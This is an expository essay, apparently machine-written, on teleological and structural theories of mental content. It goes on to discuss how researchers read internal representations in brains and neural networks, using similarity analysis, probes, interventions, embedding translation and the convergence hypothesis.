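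Balthazar raises a different problem about a species whose ancestors could compensate for changes in conditions, such as lighting, but never encountered any. Each distal cause therefore always produced the same proximal pattern, and both were present whenever perception helped the animals survive. Schulte's theory then leaves it unclear which of the two the animals' states represent. Balthazar regards this as a minor objection, which shows that the theory depends on the ancestors having used perceptual constancy, not just having had the capacity for it.

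Balthazar's main objection concerns colour constancy. The light from a surface depends on the illumination as well as on the surface, so different surfaces can send the eye the same light. Suppose white paper reflects 80% of the light and grey paper 20%. Grey paper under 100 units of light reflects 20 units, and so does white paper in shade, where only 25 units fall on it. The visual system must use the surroundings to tell which paper is white. Balthazar argues that, given how surfaces and illumination combine and how the visual system processes the result, some proximal stimulation is also present in every normal case. If he is right, constancy doesn't leave the distal property as the only candidate for what the inner state represents.

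Colour constancy is imperfect. White paper can look slightly yellow under a yellowish lamp, even to someone who easily recognises it as white. The person's state then depends on both the surface and the light, so one might conclude that it represents a mixture of the two. A defender of function-based theories can reply that a visual system that compensates only partly for the lighting may still have the function of responding to surfaces, just as a heart that pumps weakly still has the function of pumping. This is plausible for an animal that looks for ripe fruit, because the fruit's surface is a better guide to ripeness than the light falling on it. But the reply depends on what selection favoured, which colour constancy alone doesn't establish.

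### Perceiving and merely registering

Tyler Burge uses constancy to decide which states represent anything. He thinks theories like Dretske's apply the concept of representation far too widely. Some bacteria contain a magnet that reacts to the magnetic field, and this reaction helps them survive. In Burge's view, these bacteria register information, and saying that they also represent low-oxygen water, accurately or inaccurately, adds nothing to the explanation. For him, perception requires constancies, which allow an animal to keep track of a feature of its surroundings despite large changes in the proximal stimulus.

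If Burge is right, Dretske's question about the bacterium has no answer, because the bacterium's state has no content. The distality problem then arises only for systems with constancies, where there is at least some reason to prefer the distal cause. But De Sá Pereira (2023), in *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*, mentions that Ned Block, who agrees with Burge on most of these matters, doubts the role Burge gives to constancy.

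Burge also argues that biological functions cannot explain accuracy, because a perception can be inaccurate without any failure of function. An animal that flees from a harmless shadow has perceived inaccurately, but its habit of fleeing at the slightest sign of danger may be what protects it from predators.

De Sá Pereira agrees with Burge about bacteria but defends function-based theories of genuine perception. A tiger stalking a deer has to track the deer's size, colour and position as the distance and the light change. Few hunts would succeed if the tiger perceived these things inaccurately, so selection would have favoured accurate visual systems. This shows that accuracy is often useful, but Burge's argument concerns cases where inaccuracy does no harm. A defender can add that different parts of an animal have different functions. When an animal flees from a shadow, the system that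 controls its escape may be doing what it was selected for, even though its visual system has failed to distinguish a shadow from a predator.

Burge's criterion and function-based theories are also compatible. *Perceptual representations* (Schulte, 2015) combines some of Burge's ideas with a theory based on the function of the producer. On such a view, constancy determines which states are perceptions, and function helps determine what they represent.

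### Content from structural correspondence

The theories discussed so far mostly assign content to one state at a time, but others begin with a set of inner states and the relations among them. Chris Swoyer argued in 1991 that a structural correspondence allows "surrogative reasoning", in which a person reasons about a representation and applies the conclusion to what it represents. For example, someone can measure two distances on a map and conclude that one town is closer than another without visiting either.

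Robert Cummins distinguished a representation's content, which he explained by isomorphism, from its target, the thing it is supposed to represent on a given occasion. If a tourist uses a map of Paris to navigate London, the map's content fits Paris, but its target is London. Cummins explained error as a mismatch between content and target. On his view, the target depends on the function of the system that uses the representation, so structure alone doesn't determine it.

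Millikan's theory also includes structure. A honeybee returning from a source of nectar performs a dance that includes a straight run, and other bees use the dance to find the nectar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, if the run is x degrees clockwise from the vertical, the nectar lies x degrees clockwise from the direction of the sun. If the run is y centimetres long, the nectar is k × y away, where k is a constant that researchers have to measure. Because this rule relates changes in the dance to changes in the nectar's location, it also gives content to a dance that no bee has performed before.

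Correspondence alone can't determine what an inner state represents, because it is too easy to find. Paris corresponds to a map of Paris as well as the map does to Paris, but Paris doesn't represent the map. A photograph of Judy corresponds equally well to her identical twin, Trudy, though it is a photograph only of Judy. As Newman's objection shows, any large enough set of things has the required structure under some relation. Correspondence also doesn't solve the distality problem. If an animal's inner states preserve the order of brightness among several lemons, they will usually preserve the order of intensity in the light from those lemons too. The match with the light may even be better, since the light is closer to the states in the causal chain.

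Nicholas Shea (2018) requires that the system exploit the correspondence between relations among its inner states and relations among outer things. His theory starts from an outcome that the system can produce from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and that natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has helped to stabilise. He also allows for systems that people have designed. A correspondence contributes to content if it helps to explain how the system achieves the outcome. This requires that the relation among the inner states affect the system's processing and that the relation among the outer things matter to its task.

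One of Shea's examples is place cells, found in the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Each cell fires mostly when the rat is in a particular place. Besides this correlation with places, the cells are related to one another. When the rat pauses, they often fire in rapid sequences that correspond to paths it could take. Cells for nearby places tend to fire one after another, so this relation among the cells corresponds to nearness among the places.

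Suppose a rat at place A can reach food at place F by going through B and C, or by going through D, and neighbouring places are equally far apart. The cells that fire at these places can fire in the order A, B, C, F or in the order A, D, F. If the rat's brain chooses a route by selecting the shorter sequence, the rat will go through D and reach the food sooner. If someone scrambled the connections among the cells so that the sequence through D became longer than the one through B and C, each cell could still fire at its usual place, but the rat would choose the longer route. The relations among the cells therefore help explain the rat's success in a way that the correlations between individual cells and places do not.

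Shea's requirement picks out the correspondence between a relation among place cells that affects what the rat does and a relation among places that affects whether it succeeds. It excludes many other correspondences. For example, we could arrange the same cells by their positions in the brain and invent a relation among places to match. But neighbouring place cells in the hippocampus need not fire at neighbouring places, and the invented relation would not help the rat find food.

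The requirement also helps with the distality problem. A sequence of place cells may correspond both to a path and to the series of sights and smells the rat would experience along it. But the length of the walk depends on how far apart the places are, not on how similar they look or smell. Many place cells also keep firing at their usual places when the lights go out, so they don't depend on one kind of sensory input.

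This account depends on how the rat's brain uses the sequences, which researchers have not fully established. Some sequences correspond to paths the rat has already taken and may serve memory instead of planning. Shea's theory may also share a problem with Millikan's, because it explains content by what leads to success. A frog benefits from a fly only if the fly carries no disease and no crow is about to eat the frog, but it is implausible that the frog's state represents all of this. Some critics think Shea's conditions for being a representation are too weak. A plant that closes its flowers in response to either cold or darkness meets his condition about a range of inputs to a small degree, though it would also have to meet his other conditions.

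A system may exploit only part of a correspondence. If the rat uses its place cells only to compare routes, it needs to know which route is shorter, but not how long either one is. Doubling every distance would not change the better choice. On Shea's approach, there would then be no reason to say that the sequences represent distances in metres, even if an experimenter found that their length was exactly proportional to the path's.

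## How far an outside observer can read a system's internal representations

A mouse has only its own sensory signals, but an experimenter can choose what to show the mouse, record its brain activity and compare the two. Researchers can do the same with an artificial neural network and record all of its internal states. They can therefore measure relations between causes and internal states that the system itself could at best infer.

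In *The Dynamics of Neural Codes in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Barrios Morales (2024) separates the old question of what a perceiver can know from the question of how neurons encode stimuli. He describes how Stringer and colleagues showed mice 2,800 natural images while recording more than 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex. About half of the variation in neural activity there is unrelated to what the animal sees. To remove it, the researchers showed the same images again and kept only the variation that the two sets of responses shared. A mouse could hardly do this, because it doesn't know when an image is an exact repeat.

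Barrios Morales thinks that neural responses contain real knowledge of the outside world, partly because he considers it reasonable to assume that no two inputs produce exactly the same response. But metameric lights, which have different spectra, can produce equal cone signals, and he himself notes that one stimulus can produce different responses at different times.

Experimenters are limited too, since they can find correspondences only with the features of the causes that they think to measure.

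### Comparing patterns of similarity

Neuroscientists developed representational similarity analysis to compare systems whose inner states have nothing obvious in common. They record a system's state for each item in a set and calculate how similar the states are for every pair of items. They then check whether these similarities have the same order as the similarities between the items themselves, or between another system's states for the same items. This tests for what Shepard and Chipman called second-order isomorphism.

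Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, applied the method to BERT and two other language models trained only on text. For each of 18 common colour words, they took each model's embedding, a long list of numbers that serves as the model's inner state for that word. They used the names that 51 people had given to 330 colour chips to place each word at the average position of its chips in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see.

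Eighteen words make 153 pairs. The researchers compared the two sets of similarities with Kendall's τ, which is

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / all comparisons.

A comparison counts as an agreement when, for example, red is more similar to orange than to green in both spaces. A value of 1 means the order is the same throughout, and 0 means no overall relation. BERT's best layer reached 0.24 when the colour words were placed in simple template sentences. If there are no ties, this means 62% of the comparisons agreed, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correspondence disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours.

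BERT did little better than much simpler methods. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored 0.23, and the best of three simple counts of which words occur near each other scored 0.17. The word patterns of ordinary text therefore contain some of the structure of colour, and simple methods can pick it up. Words that often occur in set phrases such as "Red Army" matched the colour space less well.

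A result of this kind shows that a correspondence exists. To get it, researchers must know which state belongs to which item, though not what each neuron or number does. The result doesn't show whether anything in the system depends on the similarities.

### Decoding with probes

A probe is a simple function that predicts a quantity outside a system from the system's inner states. Researchers fit it to some examples and test it on others. If z is the inner state, a linear probe predicts Wz, where W is a table of weights. Success means the state contains information about the quantity in a form a simple calculation can extract. For example, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) reports that Liétard and colleagues found that language models' states for cities and countries predict their geographical coordinates better than chance, and also whether two countries share a border.

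A flexible enough probe can memorise its examples, so researchers often add a control task. Abdou and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the three CIELAB coordinates of each colour chip, then retrained them with the coordinates shuffled among the chips. They subtracted the share of variation explained in the control from the share explained in the real task. The difference was up to 0.76 for BERT, but also 0.70 to 0.72 for the simple word counts.

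These high scores may say little about the models. A chip has no embedding of its own, so the researchers gave it the average embedding of the words people had used for it, weighted by how many people used each word. Let N be the table of these proportions, with a row for each chip, and V the table of word embeddings. The probe then predicts

NVW.

Eighteen lists of several hundred numbers are normally linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In that case, VW can be any table of 18 rows and three columns, so the probe can assign each word whatever colour coordinates fit best. Random embeddings would then do about as well, apart from the effect of the researchers' penalty on large weights. Much of the information could come from people's names for the chips. The control task doesn't rule this out, because shuffling the coordinates also breaks the link between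 names and colours. The similarity analysis avoids the problem because it compares the word embeddings directly.

Even a perfectly accurate probe shows only that information is available in a system, not that the system uses it. Similarly, a blood test can reveal what someone has eaten, but this does not mean the blood represents the meal.

### Changing the inner states

To find out whether a system uses some information, experimenters can change the inner state and watch what the system does. Suppose a network controls a robot arm that picks up lemons, and that probes can read both the distance of the lemon and the brightness of the lamp from the network's states. If w is the direction in which the state shifts as the lemon gets further away, an experimenter can replace the state z with

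z′ = z + kw

and leave the lemon where it is. If the arm now reaches too far, by an amount that fits k, the network uses the information about distance. If a similar change to the brightness reading has no effect on the arm, the network carries that information without using it for this task. Scrambling the connections among a rat's place cells, as in the earlier example of the two routes, would be an intervention of the same kind.

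Such experiments can mislead when one state carries several kinds of information. If a probe for brightness reads the state along a direction u, adding kw changes its reading by k(u · w). Unless the two directions are perpendicular, a change meant to affect only distance also affects brightness, and either could have moved the arm. A large change may also produce a state that never occurs in normal use. The experimenter therefore has to check the other readings and keep the changes small.

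An intervention can show that the arm's movement depends on a state that varies with the lemon's distance. It doesn't by itself show whether the state represents that distance or the size of the lemon's image, because the two normally change together.

### When structure alone fixes the labels

In all these methods, experimenters know which cause produced which state. If they had only the distances among the states, they might or might not be able to work out which cause produced which.

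Suppose a system has one state for each of four directions, north, east, south and west, and that the states lie at equal intervals around a circle. Of the 24 ways to assign the names to the states, eight fit the distances, as with the four evenly spaced colours considered earlier. "North" can go on any of the four states and "east" on either of that state's neighbours, and those two choices determine where the other two names go.

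Now suppose four causes, and the states they produce, lie at 0, 50, 130 and 240 degrees instead. The six gaps between them, measured the shorter way round, are 50, 80, 110, 120, 130 and 170 degrees. These all differ, so each pair of states can match only one pair of causes. A state shared by two pairs must match the cause shared by the corresponding pairs, so only one assignment of states to causes fits.

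In practice, irregularity helps only if it is larger than the measurement error. If we swap the names of the states at 0 and 130 degrees, no gap is wrong by more than 30 degrees, so errors of about 15 degrees could make the wrong assignment fit as well as the right one. Regular arrangements are the hardest to label. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a possible inner geometry in which "left", "above" and "in front" are three perpendicular directions, and "above and left" is the sum of two of them. If the three directions are equally long, any axis can take any of the three roles and can be reversed, so 6 × 8 = 48 assignments have the same geometry.

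A few known labels can resolve the ambiguity. Once we know which state goes with north, the opposite state must go with south, and only east and west can still be swapped. Knowing which state goes with east then identifies west as well.

Even a unique assignment depends on knowing which set of causes to consider. If four towns lay in the same irregular pattern as the four causes in the example, the states would fit them equally well. This is a milder form of Newman's problem, because the experimenter can name the distances the states are supposed to match.

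### Rotated worlds

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether language models represent the relations among directions and colours well enough to label an unfamiliar domain from a few examples. They used GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and four versions of the smaller GPT-2. They wrote each direction as a grid of zeros with a single 1, so a 1 near the right-hand edge stood for "right". They wrote each colour as three numbers for its red, green and blue components.

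The models might have seen such codes and grids on the web, so the researchers also rotated the worlds. After a rotation of 90 degrees, every compass word refers to a different direction, but the relations among the words stay the same. Someone told that east is "north" should conclude that west is "south". As a further control, they assigned the words at random, which destroyed the relations.

In one test, the prompt gave 20 examples that covered all the direction words, and the model had to label a new grid. In the other, it had to use words missing from the examples. It might see north, east and northeast, for instance, and have to label south. GPT-3 gave the right answer first in these percentages of cases:

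| Test | Original world | Rotated worlds | Random world |
|---|---|---|---|
| New grids, spatial words | 45% | 44% | 16% |
| New grids, compass words | 43% | 46% | 18% |
| Missing spatial words | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Missing compass words | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Missing colour words | 23% | 21% | 11% |

Guessing among the right kind of word would give 16% for spatial words, 13% for compass words and almost nothing for colours. The smaller models mostly scored close to these levels. (The text of the paper mentions over 40% for colours, which doesn't match its table. The scoring was also lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red".)

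The tests with missing words are more informative because the model could not copy the answer from an example. Its similar scores in the original and rotated worlds suggest that it relied on relations among the words rather than on remembered pairs of words and codes. They also suggest that its training on text did little to tie those relations to one arrangement of the grid, since it did about as well with a false north as with the true one. The examples in the prompt supplied enough labels to fix the arrangement, just as knowing north and east settles the assignment in the circle example. But the grids and colour codes were themselves text, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could apply the words to things it sees.

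### Whether networks converge on one representation

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) suggests that different networks develop similar inner structures because they all come to approximate the same underlying reality. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), Huh and colleagues compared networks by their patterns of similarity and found that the patterns agreed more closely as the networks became larger and more capable. This held for networks with different designs, and even between networks for images and networks for text.

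Some of the agreement may have been due to chance. Suppose we describe each of 100 items by 50 random numbers and use those numbers to predict some unrelated property of the items. The best linear fit will on average explain about half of the variation (50/99), whereas with ten random numbers it would explain only about a tenth. The fit would be useless for predicting new items, but the example shows that larger states offer more opportunities for accidental matches. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for networks and corrected for the effect. Many of the reported agreements then disappeared, though more modest, local ones remained.

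Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, subjected the idea to a more demanding test. They tried to translate between the embeddings of two networks without knowing a single pair of embeddings for the same text. They collected a million embeddings from each network, made from different passages, and trained a translator to meet several requirements. A second network should not be able to tell translated embeddings from real ones. An embedding x that is translated by F₁ and then back by F₂ should return to where it started, which means keeping

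‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖²

small. The translator should also preserve the relations between pairs of embeddings. In a test with one pair of networks, accuracy fell from 91% to zero when the researchers removed this last requirement.

Jha and colleagues measured accuracy by translating embeddings of new texts and checking whether the closest of 8,192 candidates was the correct one. For text networks built on different base models, it was correct in 82% to 100% of cases. Without translation, it was correct no more often than chance. The geometry of these embeddings must therefore be irregular enough to determine most of the labels, at least when both collections come from similar text. They chose the best of several training runs because training was unstable, so a typical run may do worse. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the same task.

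With this method, an outsider can partly read a network's states without having seen their causes. In a test with 50 company emails, Jha and colleagues translated the emails' embeddings and reconstructed rough versions of the text. For some pairs of networks, another language model classified the reconstructions as revealing information about as many as 80% of the emails. But the outsider needs a second network whose states are already interpretable, and must know that the hidden items are English texts. The method also needs plenty of data. For one pair of networks, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 embeddings from the first network but 1% with 10,000.

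Translation worked less well when the data or the networks differed more. On medical records, the accuracy of translation between networks with different base models ranged from 1% to 60%. When one of the networks was CLIP, which had learned from images as well as text, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%.

### Shared causes, shared data or shared training

Networks could agree because they respond to the same things in the world, because they learned from similar data, or because people trained them in similar ways. The translation results don't favour the first explanation over the others. Jha and colleagues state their hypothesis for networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data, and their main tests use such networks. All the networks process text, and people write about many of the same subjects in much the same way.

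Three of the networks were built on BERT, and their embeddings often needed no translation. When an embedding from one was compared unchanged with those of another, the closest match was correct in at least 99% of cases. Networks with different base models showed no such agreement before translation, so it can't explain why translation between them succeeded. But the BERT result shows that two systems can share very detailed structure because of their common origin, beyond what they share by responding to the same things in the world.

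For colour words, the data probably explain much of the agreement, since word counts alone reproduce part of the colour space. The world may still be a cause, because people write about colours after seeing coloured things. The causal chain runs from surfaces through eyes and speech to text, and a network trained on the text can inherit structure from any of these stages. For example, a network that places "red" close to "violet" reflects human vision rather than the order of wavelengths. Even if all language models agreed on this placement, that wouldn't show that they had converged on the physical structure of colour.

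Agreement between image networks and text networks is better evidence for a common cause because their inputs differ so much. The evidence is still imperfect when the image network also learned from text, as CLIP did, or when people chose which images to photograph and publish. A cleaner experiment would vary one factor at a time, for example by training identical networks in the same way on descriptions of two artificial worlds with different structures. If the networks still developed the same internal pattern, the training would have to be the cause. If the pattern matched each world's structure even when the networks' design and objective changed, the case for shared causes would be much stronger.

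### Checking networks against a physical system

A more direct approach is to compare a network's states with measurements of the world, not with another network. The cyclone study by Yao and colleagues does this with 3,928 storms from 1980 to 2024. They call a representation structurally isomorphic to a physical system if

z = Ay + ε,

where y is the physical state, such as the storm's central pressure and wind speed, z is the network's state, A is a linear map that never merges two physical states, and ε is an error that must stay small under all conditions. This is stricter than isomorphism in the ordinary sense because the map has to be linear, but looser because it tolerates small errors.

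The researchers fitted linear probes to networks trained on general collections of images, without changing the networks. The probes predicted pressure fairly well in moderate storms, but the errors rose sharply for every family of networks in intense storms, with pressures below 980 hectopascals. More flexible probes showed the same gap, so the linear form of the probe did not cause it.

They also checked whether the predicted quantities were related as they should be. For a given central pressure, storms near the equator have stronger winds than storms farther away, because the Earth's rotation deflects air less near the equator. The probes' estimates of this difference in wind speed were off by about 20% in moderate storms and 55% in intense ones. A network's states can thus contain some information about two quantities and still distort the relation between them.

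To see what had happened inside the best-performing network, Yao and colleagues calculated the effective number of dimensions in which its states varied,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the amount of variation along the i-th independent direction. Four directions with equal variation give 4, while one direction with all the variation gives 1. In intense storms the number fell by about 60%, so the network had squeezed storms that differed physically into a narrower range of states.

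Images of more intense storms are less informative, but they still contain more information than these networks preserved, because a network trained from scratch to predict pressure made smaller errors. This result counts against a simple version of the convergence hypothesis. Networks from several families lost the same physical differences, so networks may resemble each other partly because they omit the same information, as well as because they capture the same information. A single average score is also a poor guide to correspondence. The same kind of network did well on storms recorded by a weather agency whose data the researchers had left out of training, and only the comparison by intensity revealed the failure.

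### Whether a correspondence gives a network content

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a network's states would be about the world if they closely matched its structure.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning. They hold that meaning comes from conceptual role, which is how an inner state relates to other inner states. If so, a model could capture much of what "north" means without any contact with places, by representing how north relates to south and east. Critics reply that words get their meaning from how people use them in the world outside language, which a model trained only on text never encounters.

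GPT-3 could use the same relations in a world where "north" referred to true north and in a rotated world where it referred to east, so the relations among its states didn't determine a direction. A defender of conceptual role can accept this and say that the relations are only one part of meaning, as the title of Piantadosi and Hill's paper suggests. But someone who thinks the states are about north in particular has to add something, perhaps the history of the word, since the model learned "north" from people who were talking about north. The model would then resemble people born blind, who learn about colours from sighted people. But blind people also use colour words to deal with objects, as when they choose clothes, and a model that only continues texts does not.

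Jha and colleagues take successful translation as evidence of a universal structure that encodes what texts mean. Landau and Keren argue that agreement between networks doesn't establish what the networks represent. They cite Fodor's disjunction problem, which implies that measuring correlation doesn't show which of a state's causes count as errors. Comparing two networks doesn't help, because both may make the same errors. They conclude that the evidence supports only the weaker claim that networks trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures.

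This seems right about content. If two people read the same novels and kept notes on the characters in private codes, someone with enough of the notes could translate between the codes by comparing their patterns, even though the characters never existed. So the match between the notes doesn't by itself determine what they are about.

Landau and Keren are less convincing when they connect the disjunction problem with the chance agreements that Gröger and colleagues found. The disjunction problem arises even when a correlation is genuine, so a statistical correction that removes chance agreements does not solve it. A state that represents dogs may also occur reliably when the system sees a fox in poor light, and more data will not show whether those cases are mistakes.

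Landau and Keren propose looking at the function of a network's inner states. Networks have no history of natural selection, but on Shea's account, training or design can also give an inner state a function. Researchers would have to find out which parts of a network use a state and how this contributes to success at a task. Landau and Keren therefore recommend mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's components interact to produce its output. They doubt that it makes sense to ask what a state represents without reference to any task.

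On this approach, the answer may differ from one network to another. A cyclone network trained on measured pressures succeeds only when its output agrees with those measurements, so a state that leads it to a wrong pressure is plausibly in error. It remains open whether the state represents the pressure or the instrument's reading. A language model trained only to predict the next word succeeds when its prediction matches the text, whether or not the text is true. If most of its training texts described a red mineral as green, the training would reward the model for predicting "green". The states behind that prediction would have worked as the training required, which suggests that they represent something about how people write. Further training that rewarded true answers and penalised false ones would change this, because the mineral's actual colour would then help to explain which states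 succeed.
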